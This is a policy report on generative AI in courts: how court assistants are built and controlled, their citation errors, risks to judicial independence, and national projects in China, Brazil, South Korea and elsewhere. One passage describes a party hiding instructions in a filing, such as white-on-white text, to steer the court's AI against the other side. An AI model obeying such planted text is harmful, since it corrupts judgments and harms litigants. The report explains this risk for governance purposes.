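# How governments build and govern generative AI for courts

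## What a court's generative AI system consists of

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content on request. Courts in Europe, Latin America and Asia now use it to summarise case files, search case law and write first drafts of orders and judgments. A court assistant is a generative AI tool that a court or justice ministry provides to judges and their staff. It counts as state-built if a public body builds, commissions or runs it, even if a company supplies the underlying model.

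In October 2025 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, surveyed 43 member states, and 33 answered. According to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), 46% of the 33 had generative AI in their courts, mostly for summaries and editorial help. Of the states with generative AI, 74% used standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% had custom-built systems, so some had both. Judges also bring in their own tools. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44% of judges and other court professionals had used AI at work, but only 9% worked for an organisation with guidelines on it.

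*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) divides courts' uses of these tools into court management, interfacing with the public, and core judicial functions. Court management includes routing cases and indexing long files. Interfacing with the public includes chatbots that explain procedures in plain language. Core judicial functions, which raise most of the legal difficulties, are legal research, analysis of the parties' arguments, and drafting decisions.

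### Why a language model can invent a case

The generative models that courts use are large language models. They learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They write an answer by repeating that prediction, each time based on the request and the words already produced. According to the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the result is the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. This process does not include looking up cases. The model also chooses each word partly by chance from a range of probable ones, so the same request can give different answers on different occasions, as Ferrari and her co-authors point out.

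A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces as fluently as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucinations statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of classifying statements as true or false. A language model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus two correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

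Where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will produce some false output unless it declines to answer. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so a model tuned to do well on them guesses. The volume and page number of a court decision seem to be like birthdays, since nothing in the dispute predicts them.

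The rate of false citations varies greatly between models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) put the same 92 requests for American legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% were false in the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% in the best release of mid-2024 and 6.57% in GPT-5.1 of late 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better, at least on statutes. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) tested 33 models on Thai court cases. Claude Fable 5.1, without a search tool, invented none of the 6,157 statute sections it cited, while a small open model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53%.

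Case law may be harder. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on case authorities without giving them a database, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 on finding and completing citations. Models also do worse on law that is thinly covered in their training text. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a small test of three models, all three cited the EU's data protection regulation correctly at least 94% of the time, but Saudi Arabia's data protection law only between 6.5% and 40% of the time. A court in a small jurisdiction should expect accuracy closer to the Saudi figures.

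### One request, layer by layer

In a hypothetical case, a landlord sues for eight months' unpaid rent. The tenant replies that the heating failed in the winter of 2023 and that the law let her pay less. Parliament rewrote the relevant section in 2025. The judge opens the court assistant, attaches the file and asks for a draft judgment.

The base model is the general language model on which the assistant runs. It supplies the grammar, the legal register and whatever tenancy law its training text contained. The UK Judiciary warns that the legal output of public models often rests heavily on American and historic material. A court that wants to run the model on its own servers generally needs one with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's files, but open-weight models are weaker. On a ten-point scale that follows the marking of the Thai bar examination, the best open-weight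 model that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested scored 6.39 with a search tool, against 7.78 for the best commercial one.

Before judges use the system, the builder may fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on chosen texts such as the country's past judgments. CEPEJ calls models with legal training a critical requirement, because a word like "consideration" means one thing in a contract case and another in ordinary speech. The Thai results support this less than one might expect. Across nine models with extra Thai or legal training, the training added little knowledge of the statutes. In the larger models, it mostly changed how they used the search tool. One legal model searched more than its base and gained 0.63 points, while another stopped searching and lost 0.58. These nine comparisons cover only one country's law, but they suggest that fine-tuning on judgments would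 make the rent draft sound like the court's own work without making its law much more reliable.

To answer questions about the law, the assistant needs retrieval, in which software turns the judge's request into a search of a chosen database, picks out passages from statutes and earlier judgments, and gives them to the model to answer from. Of the 33 models in the Thai test, 27 scored higher with a search tool, and the other six mostly failed to use it. Retrieval reduces false answers but does not eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

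In the rent dispute, the danger is harder to notice. The dispute concerns the winter of 2023, but a database that holds only current statutes will return the 2025 text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that half cite law that has since changed. When they gave models the current version of an amended section instead of the version in force at the time, scores fell by 0.25 points on average, and by 0.45 where the rule itself had changed. In one real case, a court had refused a social security payment to a dead woman's sister. Given the later text, a model ranked the sister first among those entitled to it.

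The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user types. The judge may never see it. The instructions might require the model to cite only documents from the database, to follow the top court's settled line on rent reductions, or to end every draft with a proposed outcome. The instruction on rent reductions would apply in every rent case in which a judge used the assistant.

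The next part of the model's input is the prompt, which the judge writes. The prompt "Draft a judgment" lets the model decide which side wins, whereas a request to set out each side's evidence on the heating does not. Ferrari and colleagues warn that bias can enter through how users phrase their questions as well as through the training data. The input also includes the case file, most of which the parties wrote. A filing can contain a hidden instruction, which is text that someone has concealed to steer the court's AI, for instance in white letters on a white page. The landlord's claim could contain a hidden instruction to treat the heating complaint as unproven.

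The draft the system produces will read well, and its errors may be hard to see. Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five types: a case that does not exist, a case name attached to another case's reference, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the point. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models answering from memory and found that only about half of the norms they cited were correct. The rest were either the wrong norm or one that did not exist. Checking that each source exists would catch the invented norms but not the real ones cited in error.

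The judge has to find the remaining errors, but might miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including judges' own orders. False citations can get an order overturned whether or not AI produced them. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that a US appeals court vacated an injunction in October 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. The first judge's orders had cited invented parties and quotations and a nonexistent case.

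A usage log remains after the judge signs. It records who used the assistant, when, and for what. CEPEJ wants full traceability and points to an international standard under which organisations keep detailed logs of inputs, outputs, errors and user interactions. In the rent dispute, the log could hold the judge's name, the prompt and the unedited draft. An appeal court could use it to trace an error, and a court president could use it to count how often the judge departs from the assistant's drafts.

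### Independence and a fair trial

A court president who did that would affect the judge's internal independence, which is freedom from pressure by senior judges and court managers outside the appeal process. External independence is freedom from pressure by government, companies or the parties. The Council of Europe's *Judges* (2010), a recommendation to member governments, covers both. It recommends that superior courts not instruct judges on how to decide individual cases, except in preliminary rulings or on appeal. A system prompt that tells the model to follow the top court's line comes close to such an instruction, although it is addressed to the model and not to the judge.

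On external independence, Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concern that governments and companies could influence courts through the design, training and deployment of their AI. If the landlord in the invented case were a state housing company, the government might be both a party to the dispute and the author of the system prompt.

Judicial independence protects the parties as one part of their right to a fair trial. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both guarantee a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, which Satterthwaite reads as a right to a human judge. The parties must have a real hearing, which they may not get if the judge works from a summary that omits a tenant's letters about the boiler. They must also have equal opportunities to put their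 case (equality of arms). A landlord whose lawyers have learned how the assistant summarizes filings has an advantage over a tenant without a lawyer.

Finally, under the Council of Europe's recommendation, judges must give reasons for their judgments but need not otherwise justify themselves. CEPEJ applies the same principle to AI, so judges need not explain why they departed from an AI system's suggestions. UNESCO worries that they will start doing so anyway and that judgments will turn into explanations of why the AI was wrong, a concern Satterthwaite repeats.

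These standards apply to some tasks that look purely administrative, such as case allocation. CEPEJ's plan for gradual adoption puts help with allocation in its first phase, among basic functions that do not directly affect decisions. But the Council of Europe's 2010 recommendation treats allocation as a matter of internal judicial independence and requires objective criteria set in advance. A tool that sent rent cases to the judge who usually finds for landlords would influence the outcomes of those cases.

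### Who can control each layer

A different body can control each layer. One such body could be a judicial council, which administers courts separately from the government ministry. The Council of Europe recommends that judges chosen by their peers fill at least half of a council's seats.

| Layer | Who could control it |
|---|---|
| Base model | The company that trained it; a ministry, council or court that runs an open-weight model itself |
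| Fine-tuning | Whoever selects the texts: ministry, council, top court or contractor |
| Retrieval | Whoever keeps the database: ministry, council, top court or a legal publisher |
| System prompt | The operator: ministry, council, top court or company |
| Judge's prompt | The judge, or staff working for the judge |
| Draft | The judge who signs it |
| Usage log | Whoever runs the servers: ministry, council, court or company |

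CEPEJ's guidelines are inconsistent about who should control a court's AI system. In one passage, CEPEJ says the judiciary should have exclusive control of all technology and data. In another, it allows judicial authorities or "governmental entities" to control the infrastructure, or to share the work with a supplier when the model is commercial. The difference is large in practice, because some courts run their own computing and others depend on a ministry. Brazil's courts build their own systems, and a national judicial council regulates them. In Spain, the justice ministry developed the generative tools, according to *AI in Government*, an overview of public-sector AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In England and Wales, court staff need approval from a manager in the courts service to use AI on a laptop from the courts service or the Ministry of Justice.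 CEPEJ also wants courts to be able to change supplier without losing functions and to audit the algorithms and training data. Where a ministry has signed the contract, a court may have to ask the ministry for either.

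## How governments build or buy AI for their courts

The people who write the code for a court assistant, or sign the contract for it, decide early which parts of it judges can later change. A state can train its own legal model, have a court's programmers build an application around an existing model, hire a consortium to do the whole job, or buy per-user licences for an AI office assistant. Many countries do more than one of these at once. In Brazil and the United States, individual judges also use general chatbots they chose themselves.

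### What European courts report

CEPEJ's October 2025 survey is the best available count of how many European states use standard and custom products. Among the states that have generative AI in their courts, the shares using each kind add up to 126%, so at least a quarter use both. No state mentioned using generative AI to quantify the likely outcome of a case.

Ten of the 43 states did not answer the survey. The share of states with generative AI in their courts, reported as 46%, would be about 35% if none of the ten had it and about 59% if all of them did. The survey also counts states rather than judges, so a pilot in one courthouse counts the same as a licence for every judge in the country.

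CEPEJ also keeps a public inventory of court technology. According to its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), the inventory holds 176 tools, most of them European, of which 51 were added in 2025. Thirty-three of the new tools fall at least partly under "decision support", which covers tasks such as summarising texts and extracting facts from applications. CEPEJ sees a shift towards language models for research and drafting, whereas earlier entries mostly concerned plain digitalisation.

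The total of 176 is a poor measure of how much generative AI courts have. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *Εφαρμογές ΤΝ στα δικαστικά συστήματα* (2026), a copy of the inventory from February 2026, lists five functions of a single document-analysis suite at Spain's justice ministry as five systems, including one that finds dates and one that finds quantities. Many other entries are for systems with no generative AI. Some entries are also old. The one for OLGA, a German tool that sorts lawsuits over diesel emissions, still gives the court's caseload for October 2022.

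### China's national legal model

In November 2024 China's Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, a large language model for legal work and the first that the court owns. Sprick describes its development in *AI for China's Courts*. The People's Court Press, the court's publishing house, manages the project through its electronic publishing division. A language-processing laboratory at Tsinghua University did the technical work with ModelBest, a company that grew out of the university. Faxin is based on ModelBest's MiniCPM, which derives from Qwen, a model family from the e-commerce group Alibaba. The developers trained Faxin on the court's databases of judgments and legal materials.

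ModelBest has private and public investors. The question-and-answer site Zhihu invested in 2023 and the equipment maker Huawei in 2024. The city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen followed in 2025, as did Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company. Sprick argues that this mix aligns the company's commercial incentives with the state's political ones. Few courts elsewhere have a supplier partly owned by public bodies. The court that uses ModelBest is not itself an investor.

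Faxin is a foundation model, a general model on which others can build specific applications. Ferrari and colleagues describe it as a promise of relief for judges, legal professionals and the public. Local projects continued alongside it. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched its own language-model assistant for judges in the summer of 2024, some months before Faxin, and has published productivity figures for the assistant.

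It is hard to tell how widely Chinese judges use these tools. Sprick repeats a claim that 98% of Chinese courts are "employing generative AI", which comes from a 2023 report on court computerisation. The report predates Faxin, and the figure may well include older software that fills in templates, so it is weak evidence of how many courts use the current tools. Of the large national systems, Faxin has the best-documented origins, but its performance is the least documented. Sprick found no public score for it on the standard Chinese test of legal models, and he gives no price.

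### Brazil's judge-programmers

Brazilian courts had an enormous backlog when they turned to generative AI, with about 83.8 million active cases in 2023. Ferrari and colleagues calculate that the average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. By 2021, claimants were filing 97.2% of new cases electronically, so an AI assistant could read the files without anyone scanning them first.

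Several courts then built their own assistants. ASSIS, at the state court of Rio de Janeiro, connects to the court's case management system and drafts decisions from the case file and earlier case law. The Supreme Court launched MARIA in December 2024. It writes summaries and headnotes (the short digests at the top of a Brazilian judgment), which the justices then edit. The Superior Court of Justice, which unifies the interpretation of federal law, launched Logos in February 2025 to prepare draft rulings and assessments of cases. The labour courts launched ChatJT a month later.

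The fullest account of ChatJT is Ferrari's *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*. Ferrari is a federal judge who uses AI daily and sat on the working group that drafted the national rules, so she has first-hand knowledge of judicial AI and some stake in its success. She writes that a judge who can program typically leads a Brazilian judicial AI project, with support from the IT staff of the court or of the National Council of Justice, Brazil's judicial council. ChatJT can search the decisions of all labour courts, at every level, and read the documents in a pending case.

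By November 2025, eight months after its launch, ChatJT had more than 26,000 users, who had held over a million conversations and created nearly 17,000 small assistants. Ferrari calls this adoption remarkably strong. Because use is voluntary, these figures are more informative than a count of licences would be. The average, however, is about 38 conversations per user, or roughly five a month. Some of the court staff among the users surely use ChatJT every day, but on average people consulted it now and then rather than doing their work in it.

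Ferrari does not name the base model for any of the four assistants. She says users can create "custom GPT assistants", which hints at OpenAI's technology but does not confirm it. The courts clearly control the application, its connection to their files and the rules of use, but it is unclear who controls the underlying model, and therefore how Brazilian these systems are.

The National Council of Justice also had to decide what to do about judges who had already subscribed to ChatGPT or Claude. Its Resolution 615 of March 2025 gives preference to court tools, but lets judges contract privately with a commercial service where no court tool is available. Ferrari explains that a ban risked stalling work that judicial schools were already teaching, and would have been hard to enforce because a skilled user's reliance on AI is difficult to detect. Judges who use private tools must meet conditions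 on training, liability and confidential documents. The liability rule applies only to private tools, which Ferrari reads as an incentive to use the court's own.

This way of working leads to duplicated work. Brazil's judiciary has five self-governing branches, and first-instance judges have wide freedom to try out tools. Ferrari and colleagues say this freedom led to much of the innovation but also caused coordination problems. The council now requires courts to register every AI tool on a national platform, Sinapses, partly to avoid fragmentation. But the council does not oversee the Supreme Court, which owns MARIA.

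### South Korea's consortium

In July 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court signed a four-year contract with a consortium led by KT, the country's former telephone monopoly, to build an AI platform for court work. The contract is worth 14.5 billion won, roughly ten million US dollars. Chang (2025), in *KT, Supreme Court 'AI Platform for Supporting Court Work' Construction*, reports that KT designs the platform, LBox contributes its experience of running the AI tools it sells to lawyers, and Konan Technology contributes data search and labelling. The fourth member is MT Data. The platform is based on several language models, including a legal version of KT's own Korean model, Mi:dm 2.0. It is meant to search judgments and statutes, extract and summarise the issues in a case, and help draft judgments. The Supreme Court hopes it will shorten trial delays.

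The project became a political issue in October 2026. *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (최, 2026) reported figures that Kim Dong-a, a Democratic Party member of parliament, had obtained from the courts. The courts had a 2026 budget of 10.817 billion won for two AI projects, with 4.239 billion for the platform and 6.578 billion for a separate tool to support sentencing. By September they had spent none of it. Kim called it a typical waste of budget, since the courts were asking for another 6.796 billion won for 2027.

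The headline figure of zero understates spending on the platform. The courts spent 577 million won of the 2025 budget by the end of that year, then carried over 3.895 billion won and spent it in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to about 4.5 billion won. If all of that went to the consortium, the courts had paid about 31% of the contract roughly a year into its four-year term, which is not slow. They had also signed the second year's contract in April. By contrast, the Sentencing Commission, which received its first budget for the sentencing tool in 2026, had not yet chosen a company to build it.

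Judges' opinions of the platform should worry the courts more than the accounts do. KT announced that it would show pilot results at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in March 2026, according to Financial News' *AI Goes to the Supreme Court and Schools* (2026). The platform was still in trial operation in September, according to Edaily's *법원공무원, AI에 밀려날까…'감축 아닌 재배치' 제안* (2026), an article about a conference on the future of court staff. In November, Edaily's *엉뚱한 판례만 주르륵"…판사가 외면하는 '재판지원 AI'* (2026) reported that some judges shun the tool. A civil judge at the Seoul Central District Court told the newspaper that some associate judges try to use it, but that it often produces irrelevant results and is good only for reference. Another comment in the article rated it below general generative AI and on a level with an ordinary web portal's search engine.

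Two comments are weak evidence, and a newspaper looking for a story about a failing project will find people to complain. The platform was also only sixteen months into a four-year contract. But the complaint concerns search, which is the easiest function for a judge to check and the one the drafting functions will depend on. It also shows that judges measure a court-built assistant against what they have seen commercial chatbots do.

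### Ministries, agencies and office licences

India's National Informatics Centre, the government's own technology agency, built LegRAA, an assistant that helps judges with legal research and document analysis. This spares the courts a negotiation with a company, but it also gives an agency of the executive control over a tool judges use for research, and the executive is a party to a great many cases in those courts. An older Indian project, SUPACE, catalogues earlier decisions for the Supreme Court. It was still listed as a pilot in the February 2026 copy of CEPEJ's inventory, five years after it began.

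England and Wales bought a commercial product, giving judges Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, in April 2025. CEPEJ cites this rollout as an example of how states make commercial tools acceptable for courts, through confidentiality agreements, protection of usage data, and a guarantee that the supplier will not train its models on what users type. Copilot had the advantage of already existing, but it was not designed for judges, and its information about English law comes only from its base model's training or its search function. The British government also plans assistants for the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases.

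Switzerland's Chat-TF removes the parties' names from a query, sends the text to an outside service such as ChatGPT, and puts the names back into the answer. This approach is cheap and lets the court switch to a better chatbot when one becomes available. But the remaining details can still identify the people involved, as in a case about a poisoned village well or a mayor's divorce.

Other states are building their own tools. Portugal is developing a "Virtual Assistant to the Judge" to do some of the work of a human adviser, according to the European Criminal Bar Association (2025). It extracts information from documents, runs searches and helps to prepare judgments. CEPEJ lists a Bulgarian model that drafts judicial acts from binding case law and from judgments selected by appellate judges. It should eventually flag inconsistent decisions too.

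German projects are smaller and more local, because the federal states run most of the courts. They also tend to start from a particular bottleneck. OLGA exists because one higher regional court had more than 13,000 diesel cases, with complaints that often ran to over a hundred pages. ASTRA, a pilot of the justice ministry of Baden-Württemberg, helps judges navigate very large civil files. The regional court in Hechingen and the higher regional court in Koblenz have tried Codefy, which structures lawyers' briefs. StruKI, a newer project, handles legal aid applications, cost orders in mass proceedings and the anonymisation of documents. Several of these tools sort and label text and may never generate any, but they follow CEPEJ's advice more closely than the large national projects do. CEPEJ tells courts to identify the problem first and to use generative AI only where ordinary software is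 not enough.

Singapore began with tools for the public. Its 2023 small claims pilot uses generative AI to tell people how to proceed with a claim, which forms they need and what evidence they should have, such as receipts. The designers also hoped it could suggest settlement. The inventory lists three other chatbots from the same year, on neighbour disputes, criminal cases and wills. None of the four helps judges decide cases, so an error would mislead a litigant but would not go directly into a judgment.

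### American courts without a national project

The United States has no equivalent of Faxin or the Korean platform. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this to decentralised court governance, early trouble with software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, and a strong attachment to judges' autonomy. American courts have adopted few purpose-built systems and have run many local experiments instead.

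In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University, working with the New York City Bar Association, sent a survey on AI use to 502 randomly chosen federal judges, from bankruptcy courts up to the courts of appeals. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that the researchers, one of whom is a federal judge, concluded that AI is "not yet a routine, embedded part" of most judges' decision-making.

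Only 112 of the 502 judges surveyed replied, and judges who have tried AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. If none of the others had used it, only about one in seven of the 502 would be users. The true share is probably well above that, but the survey is not enough to conclude that most federal judges use AI. The finding that regular use is rare looks safer, because the likely bias would overstate use.

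In a smaller study, the National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, interviewed 13 early adopters in ten states. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the interviewees found generative AI most useful for administrative work such as planning training events and drafting speeches, and only some used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* describes a few judges elsewhere who have gone further and built something like a court assistant themselves. They upload procedural rules, local regulations and internal guidelines to a commercial service and instruct it to answer only from those, cite its sources and flag uncertainty. This gives them a retrieval layer and a system prompt at almost no cost. But court administrators did not choose the tool and may not know about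 it, and another judge in the same court may give hers quite different instructions.

### The case for building and the case for buying

CEPEJ's guidelines favour building AI systems for courts, or at least customising them, for reasons of control, legal accuracy and secrecy. They describe general tools from large technology companies as "only a first step" towards specialised systems under public control.

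Building a tool does give the public sector more control over it. A public builder can choose the database, write the system prompt and keep the usage log, whereas a court that licenses an office assistant gets the supplier's instructions and update schedule. But public control need not mean control by judges. The builder is a judge in Brazil's labour courts and an executive agency in India, and these arrangements carry quite different risks for a court that hears claims against the government. Judicial councils have begun to take up the issue. The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary is working on guidelines on digital matters for its members, and its June 2026 report, ENCJ (2026), has a section on building technology for the judiciary.

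CEPEJ claims that general models lack the legal training to understand terms of art, and that they invent authorities because they aren't connected to verified legal databases. The evidence for the second claim is much better. In the Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, a search tool helped far more reliably than extra legal training did. Chinese results also support the second claim. Sprick reports that the legal models on the LawBench test did remarkably well at predicting criminal sentences and calculating damages, but much worse when they had to cite or apply particular articles of law.

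If that is right, a court gains more from owning a good database and a good search tool than from owning a model. It can have both while using someone else's model. But ownership does not make the search good, as the complaints from Seoul show.

The secrecy argument is strongest against judges using AI services on their own initiative. CEPEJ warns that a judge who pastes a file into an unofficial service, free or paid, may be sending it to a data centre in the United States, where the company can use it for further training. A contract can address much of this risk. CEPEJ wants contracts to forbid transfers to third parties and retraining without permission, set a date for destroying the data, say who is liable for a breach, and require regular security tests. These demands also apply to domestic builders. Kim's office complained that the rules for destroying data after the Korean project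 ended were not public.

A court's own server does not guarantee secrecy either. In 2025 attackers exploited a critical vulnerability to get into the US federal courts' filing system, and CEPEJ cites the breach in its 2026 report as a warning to others. A large cloud company may well have better security engineers than a justice ministry, but they answer to the company rather than the ministry.

The first argument for buying is quality. The best open-weight model in the Thai test scored well below the best commercial one, so a court that insists on running the model itself gets worse drafts. The gap also changes over time. The best commercial models have become much more reliable on statutes since the Korean contract of July 2025. A four-year project has to keep replacing its models or fall behind what judges have on their phones, so the Korean consortium's use of several models at once may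 prove its most useful feature.

Cost is harder to judge because so few governments publish figures. Building a system has a high upfront cost that hardly grows with the number of users, while licences cost little at first but rise with every user, at a price the supplier sets. A system with 26,000 users, like ChatJT, can spread its development costs much more widely than one built for a country with 300 judges. Yet small countries need help with local law more than most, since general models are weakest on small jurisdictions. CEPEJ adds that a fair comparison has to include energy, security, maintenance and consultants as well as the purchase price. By that comparison, small countries will usually do better not to train a model, and may do better to share an application with neighbours whose language and law are similar.

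A bought tool can be available at once, as Copilot was on the day the licences started. Building one seems to go faster when the task is narrow. Korea's contractors set out to build a platform, a legal model and search tools together, and the platform was still in trial operation more than a year after the contract. Brazil's courts built applications for fairly definite tasks, such as writing headnotes, and put three assistants into service between December 2024 and March 2025, though the Brazilian accounts do not say how long development took.

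Governments are choosing between building and buying court AI largely on principle, because they have little data on results. In its 2026 report, CEPEJ finds that no country yet systematically collects data on what court AI achieves. It sees no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, though legal work reportedly goes faster. It also criticizes developers for often pursuing the technology for its own sake, so that the tools do not always meet users' needs.

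On present evidence, the sensible choice for most courts is to rent or download a model, because few can make a good one, and to keep the database, system prompt and usage log under the judiciary's control. Brazilian courts appear to have done something close to this. The approach requires a judiciary with a few people who can program, which Brazil has but many countries lack.

### How sovereign is a sovereign system?

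Governments like to call such systems "sovereign". CEPEJ uses the word to mean that public authorities control the data and the computers and, increasingly, that the model itself is developed domestically. It praises Apertus in Switzerland and Bielik in Poland as examples of a European move away from global commercial models. But developers of national models often build on a company's model. Early versions of Bielik started from a model by the French company Mistral. China takes technological independence very seriously, yet its flagship, Faxin, is built on two layers of company models, MiniCPM and Qwen.

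Whether this matters depends on what the company can still do. The possibilities differ a good deal between arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | Can the company withdraw or change the model? | Can it read the case text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own subscription | ChatGPT or Claude in Brazil | Yes, at any time | Yes, within its terms of service |
| Licence bought for the courts | Copilot in England and Wales | Yes, within the contract | The text passes through its systems; the contract limits use |
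| Outside chatbot behind an anonymiser | Chat-TF in Switzerland | Yes, but the court can switch | Yes, without the names |
| Contractor's own model on a court platform | KT's Mi:dm in South Korea | Depends on the contract | Depends on who runs the servers |
| Fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model | Faxin, from Qwen | No, for the copy already downloaded | No, if the court runs the servers |

Downloading the weights therefore makes courts more independent of the supplier. Alibaba cannot switch off someone else's copy of Qwen, and it learns nothing from the questions that Chinese judges put to Faxin, as long as the model runs on the courts' own machines. By contrast, a supplier that hosts the model can retire the version on which a court tested its assistant, and the drafts may then change without anyone in the judiciary deciding to change them.

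Downloading the model does not remove Alibaba's influence on how it behaves. Alibaba chose the texts Qwen first learned from and shaped how it tends to answer. Fine-tuning on judgments adds to that training and changes some of its effects, but the developers of the court's version cannot inspect every habit the model has inherited. They also depend on Alibaba for the next generation. If Alibaba stopped publishing its weights, Faxin would keep working but fall behind as other models improved. Buyers in the European Union have access to some information about general-purpose models, because providers have had to produce technical documentation and be open about their training data since August 2025, as CEPEJ notes.

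One difficulty with a domestic supplier is that it is more likely than a foreign one to be a party to cases in the country's courts. KT is one of South Korea's largest telephone companies and deals with millions of customers, employees and competitors who may sue it there. Chang reports that KT also wants to use the Supreme Court contract as a starting point for selling AI based on Mi:dm to other public bodies and to companies. Nothing suggests that KT would tilt a model in its own favour, and a crude attempt would be easy to spot. But a litigant against KT could fairly ask who tuned the assistant that summarised the case, and the judge would need to offer more reassurance than the fact that KT is Korean.

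The contract therefore has to specify who owns the tuned model when the four years end. If the courts own it and can run it without KT, they can replace the contractor and keep the model tuned on their records. If KT owns it, the courts will have paid 14.5 billion won for a service, and KT will keep a product tuned on their judgments.

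## Who chooses the data the model learns from and searches

A good contract can let a court own its tuned model and run it without the supplier, but the court still depends on whoever chose the judgments. The builder chooses them once for fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, and again for retrieval, which changes only the documents the model is given when it answers. Both sets of texts often come from the same archive, so a gap in the archive affects both.

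### How a gap in the archive reaches the judge

In this invented example, a country's courts decide 1,000 rent disputes, of which tenants win 600 and landlords win 400. The court assistant's database holds all 400 landlord wins but only 200 tenant wins, perhaps because landlords' lawyers send in their victories and most tenants have no lawyer. A judge who asks the assistant how often landlords win will get a figure of 67% (400 of 600), when the true figure is 40%. Every judgment in the database is genuine, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem.

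The size of the error depends on how much more often one side's wins get into the database:

odds in the database = true odds × (share of landlord wins included ÷ share of tenant wins included)

Suppose landlords win 400 of 1,000 judgments, so their true odds of winning are 2 to 3. A database with all the landlord wins and a third of the tenant wins would show odds of 2 to 1, three times the true odds. A database with only a tenth of all judgments would show roughly the right odds if both sides' wins had the same chance of being included. One with 800 of the 1,000 would show landlords winning half the time if the missing 200 were all tenant wins. The number of documents in a legal database is therefore a poor guide to whether it is representative.

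Judges seldom ask for statistics, but they do look at lists of cases. Suppose the search tool returns ten rent judgments chosen at random. Landlords would have won at least six of the ten about 17% of the time if the tool searched the complete record, and about 79% of the time if it searched the skewed database. Real search tools choose by similarity, so the harm could be smaller or much larger. If the missing judgments include every case in which a tenant won over a broken boiler, a search for heating complaints will return only cases that tenants lost.

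Fine-tuning on the same 600 judgments has a less visible effect. Training adjusts the model until its predictions resemble the texts, and these texts contain twice as many orders for landlords as for tenants. This may make little difference in a clear case, but in a doubtful one the draft would probably lean towards the landlord, and the judge would have no list of cases to examine. The Thai tests in which legal fine-tuning added little knowledge of statutes do not rule out this effect, because they did not measure whether the models favoured one kind of party.

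A court can fix the search database in an afternoon by adding the 400 missing judgments, but it can fix the tuned model only by retraining it. If judges meanwhile move even slightly towards what the assistant shows them, next year's judgments will contain more landlord wins, and even a complete database will then still contain part of the error.

### Faxin's four sources

According to Sprick, Faxin, the model owned by China's Supreme People's Court, draws its training data from four databases in the court's information system. China Judgments Online is the public archive of court decisions. The People's Courts Case Database contains cases selected and edited by the top court. Legal Information, whose Chinese name is also Faxin, combines laws, official documents, cases and academic writing. Legal Answers Net is an internal platform that guides court staff on applying the law.

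Yu Maoyu, editor-in-chief of the court's publishing house, put the data at 320 million documents and 3.67 trillion Chinese characters in the state news agency Xinhua's report on the launch, *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024). China Judgments Online held fewer than 160 million documents, so it can account for only about half of the total. The rest presumably comes mostly from Legal Information, unless the publisher counted some judgments twice.

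Yu also described all of it as carefully and professionally annotated. At one minute per document, that would take about 2,700 person-years of full-time work. Software must therefore have done nearly all the labelling, and any mistakes it makes consistently are now in the training data.

The selected-case database, the smallest of the four, may matter most. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court launches new database of verdicts*, it opened with just over 3,700 rulings, and the court wanted it to make verdicts more standardised and consistent. The public archive held nearly 40,000 judgments for each selected case. The Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog that follows the court, reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, likes to convey judicial policy through edited cases because formal interpretations of the law take longer to draft. The court therefore uses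 these cases to show judges what it currently wants, not to provide a sample of what courts do.

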